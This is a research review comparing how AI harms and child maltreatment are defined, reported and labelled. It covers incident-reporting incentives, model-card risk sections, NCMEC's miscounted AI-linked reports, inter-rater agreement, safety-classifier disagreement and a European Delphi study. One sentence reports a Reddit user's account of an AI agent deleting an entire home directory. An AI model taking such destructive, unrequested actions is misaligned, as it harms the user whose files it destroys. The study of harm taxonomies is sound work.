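Governments have long collected data on security flaws in software, and companies mostly accept this because it helps them defend themselves against attackers. McGregor expects more political resistance to a public record of AI harms, because it could help people sue companies. He recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents and label them as such. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a long list of terms, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes, and is meant to lead to federal incident reporting.

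McGregor bases his account on his experience and conversations with companies and governments. He did not test it, but evidence from other industries supports it. Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Other research suggests that firms worried about lawsuits deliberately keep fewer records.

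A shared taxonomy would not remove this motive. The company's lawyers would worry about the account of the suicide whether it was filed under "self-harm", "psychological harm" or "unsafe output". They might worry even more with standard categories, because a plaintiff's lawyer could search for every similar case and argue that the company had known about the problem for months.

Clear definitions help more when reporting is compulsory, because they can make the duty harder to avoid but give companies no reason to report voluntarily. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

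### Designing a reporting system around the motive

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They identify seven choices that a designer has to make:

- whether the aim is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security
- whether it takes only actual harms or also near misses and hazards
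- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who can learn the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

The first choice affects most of the others. An engineer may describe a mistake frankly to someone who only wants to prevent the next one, but not to someone who can fine her employer. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both prevention and enforcement, and they suggest a separate system for each. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) likewise includes among its ideas for AI both a compulsory federal repository of validated reports and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers.

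The best-known system for learning from incidents is the one US aviation has used since 1975. NASA runs it, rather than the aviation regulator, and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million of them. Railways copied it, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Confidentiality may be necessary, but it isn't enough to get most companies to take part. AI developers have an additional reason not to report, because the details of a failure could reveal how they build their models.

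Whether a reporting system includes near misses determines how many incidents people can learn from. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. The EU's rules require reports only after serious harm, so if AI incidents follow a similar pattern, the rules will leave out most of the useful cases. But if a system accepts every report, staff may spend their time on complaints about the product.

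### What developers and researchers expect to go wrong

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* looks for gaps another way, by comparing the harms in the AI Incident Database with those that developers and researchers anticipated. For the developers' view, Rao and colleagues went to Hugging Face in July 2024 and collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85 percent of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of a risk, many copied from other cards.

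The study used the 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository to represent the risks researchers identify, and the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database to represent actual harms. The language model GPT-4o extracted the risks from the model cards and sorted these risks and the incidents into seven categories. The researchers kept a category only if the model chose it at least twice in three attempts. On a sample of 50 risks from the cards, the model's choices agreed with human labels 84 percent of the time.

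The table gives five of the categories as a share of each source.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

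Most of the developers' warnings fall into the other two categories. Discrimination and toxic content make up 44 percent of warnings but 27 percent of incidents, and technical failures and limitations make up 37 percent of warnings but 24 percent of incidents. Developers seem to write about problems they can see when they test a model, such as biased or wrong answers. They rarely mention how criminals might use it, though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15 percent of incidents.

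Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers also overlook malicious use. The evidence for this is weaker, since 17 percent is not far below 22 percent. However, misinformation's share of research is less than half its share of incidents.

Incident records are an incomplete standard for judging researchers' lists of harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18 percent of those lists but only 4 percent of incidents. Rao and colleagues think the difference reflects researchers' foresight, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news.

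The three sources also count different things. One developer's warning, copied onto a thousand model cards, counts a thousand times, while a fraud that cheats a thousand people may count as only one incident. The comparison is most useful for showing what each group tends to write about, and it can't show which harms are most common.

### Harms that people describe online

People also describe harms that no journalist or researcher has recorded. Rowe and colleagues took 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harms from AI. They then had the model build a taxonomy from the posts without giving it an existing taxonomy. It produced 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones.

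The researchers compared their taxonomy with the 24 narrower categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. It fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. It also contained harms that the expert list had no category for. One was grief at losing an AI companion, which accounted for about 8,500 posts. These peaked in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model some users had become attached to. Others were unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay, and extra work for employees when managers impose AI tools before they are ready.

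Some posts describe harms that almost any list of AI harms would include. One user returned to the computer to find that an AI agent had deleted the entire home directory. The AI Incident Database could accept this as damage to property, but only if somebody submitted it. A better taxonomy would help with the grief, which lacks a category, but the database needs another way to find cases like the deleted files.

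The Reddit figures need caution too. In a check of 50 posts that the model had selected, only 70 percent concerned AI harms. User frustration was the most common category, at 45 percent of posts, and much of it was about routine faults that few people would call harm. Reddit users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The number of posts is a poor guide to the number of incidents, because one product change can prompt thousands of posts and some posts express fear of things that have not happened. One person who had used a chatbot as a therapist was terrified that the conversations would leak, though nothing suggests that they did. Rowe and colleagues present their method as a way to find new harms early, and it suits that purpose much better than counting them.

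### What the 1.5 million reports of AI-linked child abuse contained

A count can mislead even when reporting is compulsory and the category sounds clear. US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse images on their services to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI". NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

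In July 2025 the New York Times reported that 485,000 of these reports had arrived in six months. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, and later said that none of those concerned AI-generated material. It had been scanning images from the public web before using them to train its models, and had reported apparent matches with known abuse images. But the Times headline was about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim, and many people took the reports to be about images made by AI.

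In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026), the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained that companies ticked the same box for several different things, including new AI-made images, old images in training data and text prompts that asked for abuse images. She at first understood Amazon's reports to be true matches with known images of real victims. She later added an update because Amazon had also said that it used a deliberately loose matching standard, which produced many false positives.

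Nearly all of them were false. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that it had made 1,098,047 such reports in 2025. After people reviewed them, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671.

The table combines Amazon's figures with NCMEC's breakdown of the remaining reports. NCMEC rounds its figures, and the listed parts fall about 70,000 short of 1.5 million.

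| What the report concerned | Reports | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's training data, false positives | 1,093,671 | 73% |
| Amazon's training data, confirmed abuse images | 4,376 | 0.3% |
| Abuse images in training data, other reports | Over 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Users making or possessing AI-made abuse images | Over 7,000 | 0.5% |
| Users trying to make them with an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 | 2% |
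| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | Over 145,000 | 10% |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | Over 3,000 | 0.2% |
| AI's role unclear | Over 133,000 | 9% |

About 74 percent of the reports concerned training data, but only about 1 percent concerned abuse images that somebody had identified in that data. Reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI abuse images come to about 182,000, or 12 percent, a figure that NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* also gives. That is still a large number, but the roughly one million reports about training data make it harder to take seriously.

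Separate boxes for training data and AI-made images would have prevented the first misunderstanding but would not have revealed the false positives, because Amazon would have ticked the right box even for images that were not abuse. To reveal the false positives, the form also needed to record whether a person had checked the match. Child-protection agencies make this distinction when they count reports separately from substantiated cases.

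As McGregor describes, a company that fears a lawsuit over its own product has a reason to record too little. Amazon made the opposite error. It had a legal duty to report, and it said it had over-reported so as not to miss anything. Both errors can occur in the same company, so a rise in one kind of report is poor evidence about the other.

Companies also left the same label off many files that AI had made. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000. NCMEC has also identified more than 275 children as victims of such material. Counts of reports, files and children measure different things, and the number of children, which matters most, is the hardest to obtain.

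NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed reporting system, but that companies would still decide what to put in it. Amazon's reports had included neither the image nor the digital fingerprint that produced the match, so NCMEC's staff could not have corrected the label themselves.

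## How often people put the same case in the same category

The confusion over the CyberTipline's "Generative AI" box became clear only when people asked what the individual reports contained. Researchers can look for this kind of disagreement directly by having two or more people label the same cases separately, then comparing the labels case by case.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders read the same 100 reports and decide whether each one describes neglect. Each labels 20 reports as neglect, but only 12 reports are in both sets.

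| | Second coder: neglect | Second coder: not neglect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: neglect | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First coder: not neglect | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The coders agree on 84 reports, the 12 that both call neglect and the 72 that neither does. Most of this agreement would occur even if they chose their 20 reports at random. They would then both pick neglect for about 4 reports (20 percent of 20) and both reject it for about 64 (80 percent of 80), so they would agree on 68. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the coders achieved:

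kappa = (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 16 / 32 = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. By convention, researchers call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 moderate and those between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can handle more than two raters. The usual advice is to draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80.

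Percent agreement and kappa differ most when one of the labels is rare. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people read 1,050 answers from language models and judged whether each complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.6 percent of the answers, but their kappa was only 0.66. One marked 161 answers as harmful and the other 103, so at 92.6 percent agreement they must have marked 93 of the same answers. Most of their agreement was on answers that both considered harmless, and they agreed on just over half of the 171 answers that at least one of them considered harmful.

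Kappa tends to fall as a label becomes rarer, so scores from samples with different shares of harmful cases are hard to compare. Mishra and colleagues got 0.85 for the same two raters with a version that adjusts for this. No measure of agreement shows that the raters are right, because two raters who misunderstand a definition in the same way will still agree.

### Agency labels and research labels for the same children

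*Describing maltreatment* (Runyan and colleagues, 2005) compared the types of maltreatment that US agencies had recorded with the types that researchers assigned to the same reports. The study covered 545 children in a long-term research programme, who had been the subject of 1,980 reports by the age of eight. Agencies had specified no type for 387 of these reports, about a fifth. The researchers coded the reports under two systems with written rules, one designed for research on maltreatment and the other taken from the second National Incidence Study.

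The agencies' labels differed most from the researchers' for emotional abuse and neglect. Agencies also made errors with the types that seem easiest to recognise, filing under neglect nearly 10 percent of the reports that researchers coded as physical or sexual abuse. Perhaps neglect was easier to establish, or the report described both and the caseworker recorded the more familiar one. The comparison cannot show which, but anyone who counted abuse from the agencies' labels would have missed these reports.

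The two research systems agreed very closely on physical and sexual abuse. *Variation in early-life maltreatment effects on adolescent psychopathology due to contamination*, a later study that used one of them, cites kappas of 0.72 to 0.98 from this work. Coders may therefore not need identical definitions to classify a beating the same way, as long as each definition is explicit and they follow it.

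Runyan and colleagues also tested whether the research labels predicted how the children were doing at eight better than the agencies' labels did. They looked at behaviour, symptoms of trauma and everyday skills, and adjusted for how the children had been doing at four. The research labels predicted several of these outcomes better, but only modestly.

For neglect alone, the gain was smaller still. Dubowitz, Pitts and colleagues (2005), in *Defining child neglect based on child protective services data*, studied 740 children, 481 of whom had been reported at least once. Researchers read the agencies' written accounts and coded subtypes of neglect, such as failure to meet a child's medical or hygiene needs. These codes were only moderately correlated with the agencies' own. Neglect explained only 1 to 4 percent of the differences in how children were doing at age eight, with little difference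 between the two sets of codes. Dubowitz and colleagues concluded that coding the subtypes took considerable effort and might add little to predictions, though it better described what had happened to the children.

A label can still matter if an agency uses it to choose a service. Mennen, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Child neglect*, found that official classifications understated how common neglect was, and that neglected children had often suffered other maltreatment too. They advised agencies not to choose services based on the official label. Their finding is compatible with Runyan and colleagues' finding. When children have suffered several types of maltreatment but their files list only one, some files may omit neglect and others abuse.

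### How the US Air Force rewrote its criteria

The agencies in these studies had no reason to follow the researchers' rules, but the US Air Force could make its own staff use new ones. It wanted to compare the level of family violence at each base, measured by an anonymous survey, with the number of cases the base had recorded. First it had to make sure the committees deciding these cases meant the same thing by maltreatment. Richard Heyman and Amy Slep, the psychologists who did this work, described it in a 2010 interview with Joining Forces Joining Families, a newsletter for staff of the military's family violence programmes.

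Experts and staff who reviewed the old criteria thought they covered the right subjects but were too ambiguous to apply consistently. Facts unrelated to the incident, such as a parent's drinking, could also influence a decision. Heyman and Slep drafted new criteria from the best civilian and military definitions they could find, tried them on 650 cases, revised them and ran a second trial.

Under the new criteria, the committee first decides whether a particular act took place, and then whether it had a particular impact, which can be injury, fear or a reasonable potential for injury. It substantiates the case only if both answers are yes. The Army's version also excludes some acts, such as wrestling and horseplay suited to the child's age. For the toddler left alone for an evening, a committee would ask whether the parent went out and then whether this created a reasonable potential for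 injury. Its members might still disagree on the second question, but they would know where they disagreed.

Heyman thought that requiring an impact helped most with emotional abuse. Almost everyone has yelled at a partner or a child, so a definition based only on the act would include nearly everyone. When the researchers also required an effect such as depression or substantial stress, slightly over 10 percent of survey respondents reported emotional abuse by a partner.

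In the final trial, the base committees reached the same decision as expert reviewers in 92 percent of cases. Heyman and Slep reported in 2009 that agreement stayed above 90 percent when the Air Force extended the criteria to its bases around the world. These percentages are less impressive if few cases met the criteria, because the committees and reviewers would then agree more often by chance. If each substantiated half of the cases, chance would produce 50 percent agreement, and 92 percent would mean a kappa of 0.84. If each substantiated one case in ten, chance would produce 82 percent agreement, and the kappa would be only 0.56.

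The wording of the criteria only partly explains this success. The Air Force could train every committee and order it to use the criteria, whereas the CDC can only offer its definitions to states, which have their own laws. Some committee members had also bent the rules because they believed a family could get help only if they substantiated its case. The Air Force removed that motive by making clear that services did not depend on the finding. This probably mattered a lot, because a finding can affect a service member's security clearance and next posting.

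Recorded maltreatment fell after the change. Heyman thought this was probably due in part to a clearer threshold for neglect, the most common type, and to separating findings from services. As with the state figures on child deaths, a lower count does not necessarily mean that children were safer.

High agreement also did not show that the thresholds were in the right place. Slep said in 2010 that she and Heyman had good evidence of consistency but had not yet tested whether a stricter or looser threshold would better identify serious cases. And because the committees judge particular incidents, the criteria probably work better for a beating than for years of inadequate care.

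The Army nevertheless adopted the criteria, though its committees may use their own judgement in rare cases. *Factors Associated With First Occurrences of Child Maltreatment in Military Families* analyses incidents from fiscal years 2009 to 2018 that met criteria that applied across the US military. In *Child Maltreatment in DSM-5 and ICD-11*, Slep, Heyman and Foran (2015) report that their definitions informed the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, and that the WHO was considering them for its classification of diseases.

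### Sorting AI incidents

No published study of AI incidents seems to have compared frontline decisions with those of expert reviewers across a large organisation, as the Air Force did. Most available studies measure agreement among the people who wrote the categories, who have discussed them at length. Outsiders would probably agree with each other less.

Early work described disagreement between annotators without measuring it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discussed the harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which annotators had applied to 214 of the database's roughly 750 incidents by 2024. Better definitions, examples and questions about the setting reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. With intangible harms, it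 was often hard to tell whether the harm had happened or had only been possible. Another taxonomy in the database, which sorts incidents by technical cause, handles this uncertainty by having annotators mark each fact as known or potential and record the text they relied on. Readers can then see whether two annotators disagree about the category or only about the evidence.

Kappa also requires coders to start with the same list of cases, but editors of AI incidents may start with different lists. For example, a Dutch algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who received childcare benefits. Paeth and colleagues point out that an editor could record this as one incident or as one per family. Sidhu and colleagues still consider the boundary between incidents an open question.

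*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy for AI security incidents by having three of its researchers tag the same five incidents. On average, the tags they shared made up 71 percent of all the tags they used. They differed most on the harm fields, where two of the three had much less background than the third. The overlap between ChatGPT's tags and the researchers' was lower, at around 55 percent. Five incidents are too few to establish either figure firmly.

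*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* provides a much larger test, with 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Two team members labelled the incidents separately, and the team measured their agreement on a random 150 before the two settled their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. The coders agreed less on whether to treat an uncertain harm as a worst case, with a kappa of 0.58 for the flag marking cases in which the reports didn't confirm that the harm had fully occurred.

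The coders had particular difficulty distinguishing the use of AI in an unsuitable setting from a breach of rules or regulations, so the split between these two categories is unreliable. Together they contain 625 of the incidents, or 47 percent. Both belong to a broader group of failures in how people deploy and govern AI, so confusing one with the other doesn't affect the finding that such failures (779 incidents) far outnumber faults in the models themselves (196).

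The researchers could assign each incident only one category of harm to an individual, which forced some debatable choices. In one case, an AI weapons detector at a school mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a loss of rights because he had no physical injury, but another coder could reasonably have chosen psychological harm. A coding rule can settle such a choice, but allowing coders to record both harms would make it unnecessary to choose.

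Language models have the same trouble when categories overlap. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson had three models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly security flaws, into 20 categories. They compared a sample of the labels with human decisions and estimated that the labels were right 93 percent of the time for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads. The labels were right only 13 percent of the time for weaknesses in the numerical indexes that AI systems use to search documents, because the models confused these with corrupted data. For the exposure of a system's hidden instructions, they were right 31 percent of the time. Attackers often expose those instructions to write a better injection, so one incident can belong in both categories.

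Lambros and Wilson checked these labels only for security incidents, not for the 342 broader AI harms in their collection, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Their figures measure how closely the software matched a human answer key, not how closely two people would agree.

### Judging a chatbot's answer

People who rate chatbots first need to know whether they are judging the request or the answer. Mishra and colleagues compared labels for the two across 41,944 request-answer pairs. More than half of the requests were labeled malicious, but only 3.7 percent of the answers were labeled harmful, mostly because the models did not comply. Agreement between the two sets of labels was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.06. Clearer definitions would not raise this figure much, because one set of labels describes requests and the other describes answers.

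Even when everyone judges the answer, agreement varies greatly with the kind of harm. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with disabled people to define 12 categories of harm to people with disabilities. Four annotators with experience of disabilities affecting mobility, vision, mental health or learning then judged 525 answers from three models, with two annotators per answer. Their average kappa was 0.31. Agreement was highest for stereotyping and physical harm, such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. It was lowest for pity (0.09) and for erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters.

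The annotators seem to have differed more in their thresholds than in their priorities. When they rated the prompts alone, they ranked the categories in almost the same order but gave different scores, and each gave the highest scores to categories close to their own disability. A fifth person settled the 143 disputed answers and judged 57 harmful. Including these answers raised the share judged harmful from 17.5 percent, among the answers on which the first two annotators had agreed, to 23.6 percent overall. A benchmark that drops disputed answers to get cleaner data can therefore make models look safer than they are.

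Experts in a single profession can disagree just as much. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with written descriptions of each point, and spent 90 minutes beforehand practising and discussing examples. Only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error.

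The ratings differed most for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, by about 0.6 of a point on average, and least for answers about ADHD, by 0.46. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (P = .02).

Raters agreed least on the scale for whether a chatbot was clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, and so rated 332 of the 360 answers 2. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that the second psychiatrist rated 4, the first rated 163 as 2, so averaging their scores on those answers would give a 3 that represents neither view.

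Agreement also depends on the models under test. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people used the same scale to rate the harmfulness of answers from four models. Alpha was 0.82 for GPT-4o but 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Raters most often disagreed over whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which hardly matters for safety. Reporting only one overall agreement score could make trivial disagreements look serious, or hide serious ones.

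### Safety filters built on different lists

Developers increasingly leave such judgements to classifiers, models trained to mark text as safe or unsafe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same answers, which five models gave to 346 harmful questions, with or without Wikipedia articles to draw on. Llama Guard follows the MLCommons list behind AILuminate. Google's ShieldGemma has four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

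Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma's kappa with each of the others was just under 0.5. The table gives the share of answers each classifier marked as unsafe.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
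| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Suicide | 11.8% | 22.5% | 18.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The totals in the bottom row are fairly close, but the classifiers differ on particular kinds of harm, so they aren't interchangeable. A company that used ShieldGemma alone would miss almost all answers that help with fraud, probably because none of ShieldGemma's four policies is about fraud. This is a difference in categories. The gap for chemical weapons looks more like a difference in thresholds, since the lists of both Llama Guard and ShieldGemma should cover them. Despite these gaps, the three classifiers showed broadly the same trends across models and conditions, so disagreement over single answers matters less when comparing models than when deciding whether to block a particular answer.

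A category that only one of two filters has can account for most of the difference in how often they flag text. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three filters on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between people. OpenAI's filter flagged 2 percent, ShieldGemma 1 percent and Llama Guard 28 percent. About 90 percent of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which includes medical advice and so covers much of what counsellors normally say. Without those flags, its rate would have been about 3 percent.

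The researchers then tried giving one system another's definitions, but this did not produce meaningful results, partly because some classifiers cannot use labels outside their fixed list. A crosswalk could help people compare such systems' results, but it would not change what the systems flag. Similar rates also did not mean that the systems were accurate. OpenAI's system found only 9 percent of the therapist responses that the human annotators considered inappropriate, and ShieldGemma found only 3 percent.

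Two models can also apply the same written policy differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared Llama 4, a general model from Meta, with Llama Guard on posts from the social network Bluesky, using Bluesky's own rules. Llama Guard often marked insults and profanity as safe, although the rules defined them as rude, and treated some nudity as not explicit enough to flag. A company that adopts a shared taxonomy would therefore still need to test whether its software applies it correctly.

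### Whether tighter criteria help

The categories that are hardest to recognise are partly alike in child maltreatment and AI harms. Erasure, like neglect, is an omission, which is harder to recognise than an act. Emotional abuse and pity do much of their harm through their effect on feelings the rater cannot see, so they are harder to recognise than a beating or an instruction to touch a hot pan. The evidence on AI harms is thin, though, because the low scores for pity and erasure come from only 33 and 30 answers.

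People do not reliably agree more about more serious subjects. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness, and their ratings varied more for prompts in the middle and upper part of the range than for mild ones. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the gravest cases, perhaps because they were judging what might happen after an answer rather than examining an actual injury. Agencies face the same difficulty when they judge whether an unhurt child was in danger.

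Tighter criteria probably help most when they refer to facts a rater can check, such as whether a particular act took place. For *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three researchers labelled 1,000 answers to programming requests. They discussed the labels, extended the definitions and selected examples before working separately. The labels mostly describe what the model did, such as refusing, giving a harmless reply, or answering with or without a warning. But the labellers sometimes overlooked a short warning in a long answer, and the distinction between a harmless reply and a refusal was sometimes unclear. A second reading would catch a missed warning, but the labellers would need a clearer rule to decide what counts as a refusal.

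The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study also had definitions and practice, but they had to place qualities such as empathy on a scale. Severity ratings in child protection have a similar problem. *Creating and Testing the Reliability of a Family Maltreatment Severity Classification System* describes them as often unreliable because the guidelines usually give raters only general directions. Heyman and Slep developed and tested separate criteria for severity because their earlier criteria covered only whether an incident counted as maltreatment.

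Jafari and colleagues argue that better instructions cannot remove disagreements like the one over a chatbot's limits, because they reflect different views of good care, and that AI developers should preserve the separate ratings instead of averaging them. Their argument holds for disagreements about which rule to adopt, but people can often apply a rule consistently even when they disagree with it. If the instructions had required a good answer to state that the chatbot is an AI and not a professional, the two psychiatrists would probably have agreed on nearly every answer, even if one of them thought the rule too strict. No AI study seems to have tested this directly by measuring agreement on the same material before and after rewriting the criteria.

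The Air Force could require every base to use the same rules. Nobody has that authority over AI developers, evaluators and database editors in different countries, so they would have to agree on the rules.

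## Attempts to agree on common definitions

People in both fields have tried to agree on definitions through discussion. In child protection, a large European study led to a proposed definition of maltreatment in 2025. Work on AI harms is newer and more scattered. It includes two definitions from an intergovernmental body, a compilation of existing lists, a taxonomy written by volunteers, and machine-readable vocabularies.

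### A European definition of child maltreatment

Euro-CAN, a network of researchers and child-protection practitioners, wants European countries to collect comparable data on maltreatment. Its members compared the existing classification systems and found 14 criteria for deciding what counts as maltreatment, such as the severity of the harm. The systems did not all use the same criteria or define them the same way.

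The network ran a Delphi study to find out which criteria experts would accept. In a Delphi study, people answer a survey in repeated rounds and see the group's answers before they answer again. *Defining child maltreatment for research and surveillance* (Cowley, Lamela and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The panel had 70 members from 34 countries, nearly all in Europe. They rated a list of statements three times between April and December 2023, and 66 members took part in the final round. They could agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or otherwise, but had no neutral option.

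The researchers defined consensus beforehand as at least 70 percent of the panel taking the same side in the last round. Between rounds they reworded unclear statements and added new ones based on the panel's comments, so the list grew from 21 statements to 31. The panel reached consensus on 26 of them.

The table gives the percentage who agreed with some of the statements. A dash means that the round had no comparable statement.

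| Statement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect is a broad type of maltreatment with subtypes | – | 99 | 97 | Accepted |
| The act or omission must have caused harm or be able to | 81 | 80 | 86 | Accepted |
| The perpetrator must have power over the child | – | 71 | 80 | Accepted |
| The perpetrator must be responsible for the child | – | 59 | 62 | No consensus |
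| The child and perpetrator must have a relationship of trust | – | 49 | 62 | No consensus |
| The perpetrator can be a stranger | – | 59 | 52 | No consensus |
| The perpetrator can be a peer | – | 66 | 50 | No consensus |
| The act or omission must be intentional | 40 | 35 | 23 | Rejected |
| The harm must be severe, or potentially severe | 43 | 38 | 25 | Rejected |
| The act or omission must be continual or repeated | 47 | 38 | 24 | Rejected |
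| Somebody, such as an authority, must have confirmed it | 50 | 36 | 30 | Rejected |

The panel agreed most strongly about categories. Besides accepting neglect as a type of maltreatment, 90 percent thought every form of neglect is either a failure to provide or a failure to supervise, which is how the CDC divides it. Ninety-seven percent wanted "psychological" as the general term for emotional, cognitive and behavioural maltreatment.

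Under the definition that Cowley and colleagues built from these answers, a parent who goes out for the evening and leaves a sleeping two-year-old alone has maltreated the child. The parent has power over the child, has failed to supervise, and has created a possibility of harm. It doesn't matter whether the parent meant well, had done it before or had come to an agency's attention. Although the UK supplied seven panellists, more than any other country, the definition conflicts with England's guidance, which requires neglect to be persistent. It also conflicts with UNICEF's classification, which requires an act or omission to be deliberate.

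### How strong the consensus is

The panel consisted mainly of people who study or treat maltreatment. Of its 70 members, 48 were academics and 25 worked in healthcare, with some holding more than one role. It also included nine child-protection professionals, four adults who had experienced maltreatment as children, two legal professionals and one police officer. The researchers did not recruit teachers, and some groups were too small for them to compare answers across professions.

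The panel's makeup matters most on the question of whether maltreatment must be officially confirmed. A researcher who surveys adults about their childhoods needs a definition that includes cases no agency knew about, but a judge cannot act on an allegation that nobody has examined. In the first round, 50 percent of the panel thought confirmation unnecessary. In the last, exactly 70 percent did, which was the threshold for agreement, so the statement would have fallen short if one more panellist had wanted confirmation. A panel with ten police officers and lawyers might well have reached a different result, though we cannot tell from this study.

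Changes in the panel's answers between rounds are also hard to interpret because the wording of the questions changed. The researchers first asked whether features such as repetition were "important to consider" in defining maltreatment, but by the third round they asked whether such features were "essential". A panellist who thought repetition important but not essential could answer differently without changing her mind. The final wording is clearer and a better guide to what the panel thought, but the change from earlier answers doesn't show that discussion persuaded anyone.

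Some of the wording remained confusing to the end. Ninety-five percent of panellists agreed that abuse by a family member was "specific to" child maltreatment, and 83 percent then agreed that it was "specific to" violence against children, the wider category. It cannot be specific to both, so many panellists must have read the phrase as "included in". Differences between languages added to the confusion. The Icelandic word for "perpetrator" refers only to adults, and Polish has no separate words for abuse and violence in this context.

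All four failures to reach consensus on child maltreatment itself concern who can commit it. The article's text describes the panel as agreeing that strangers and peers could not be perpetrators, but its figures show an almost even split. The proposed definition avoids the question by requiring only that the perpetrator have power over the child. WHO's definition refers to responsibility, trust or power, and some panellists found power the easiest of the three to measure. But a stranger who sexually assaults a child in a park has power over the child at that moment. The proposed definition doesn't settle whether a "position of power" must exist before the assault, so it is unclear whether this case counts.

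Two of the categories overlap, as Cowley and colleagues acknowledge. The new definition treats psychological neglect, such as ignoring a child's need for affection, as a subtype of psychological maltreatment, but it also fits under neglect. Two countries could therefore follow the definition and still report different totals for neglect.

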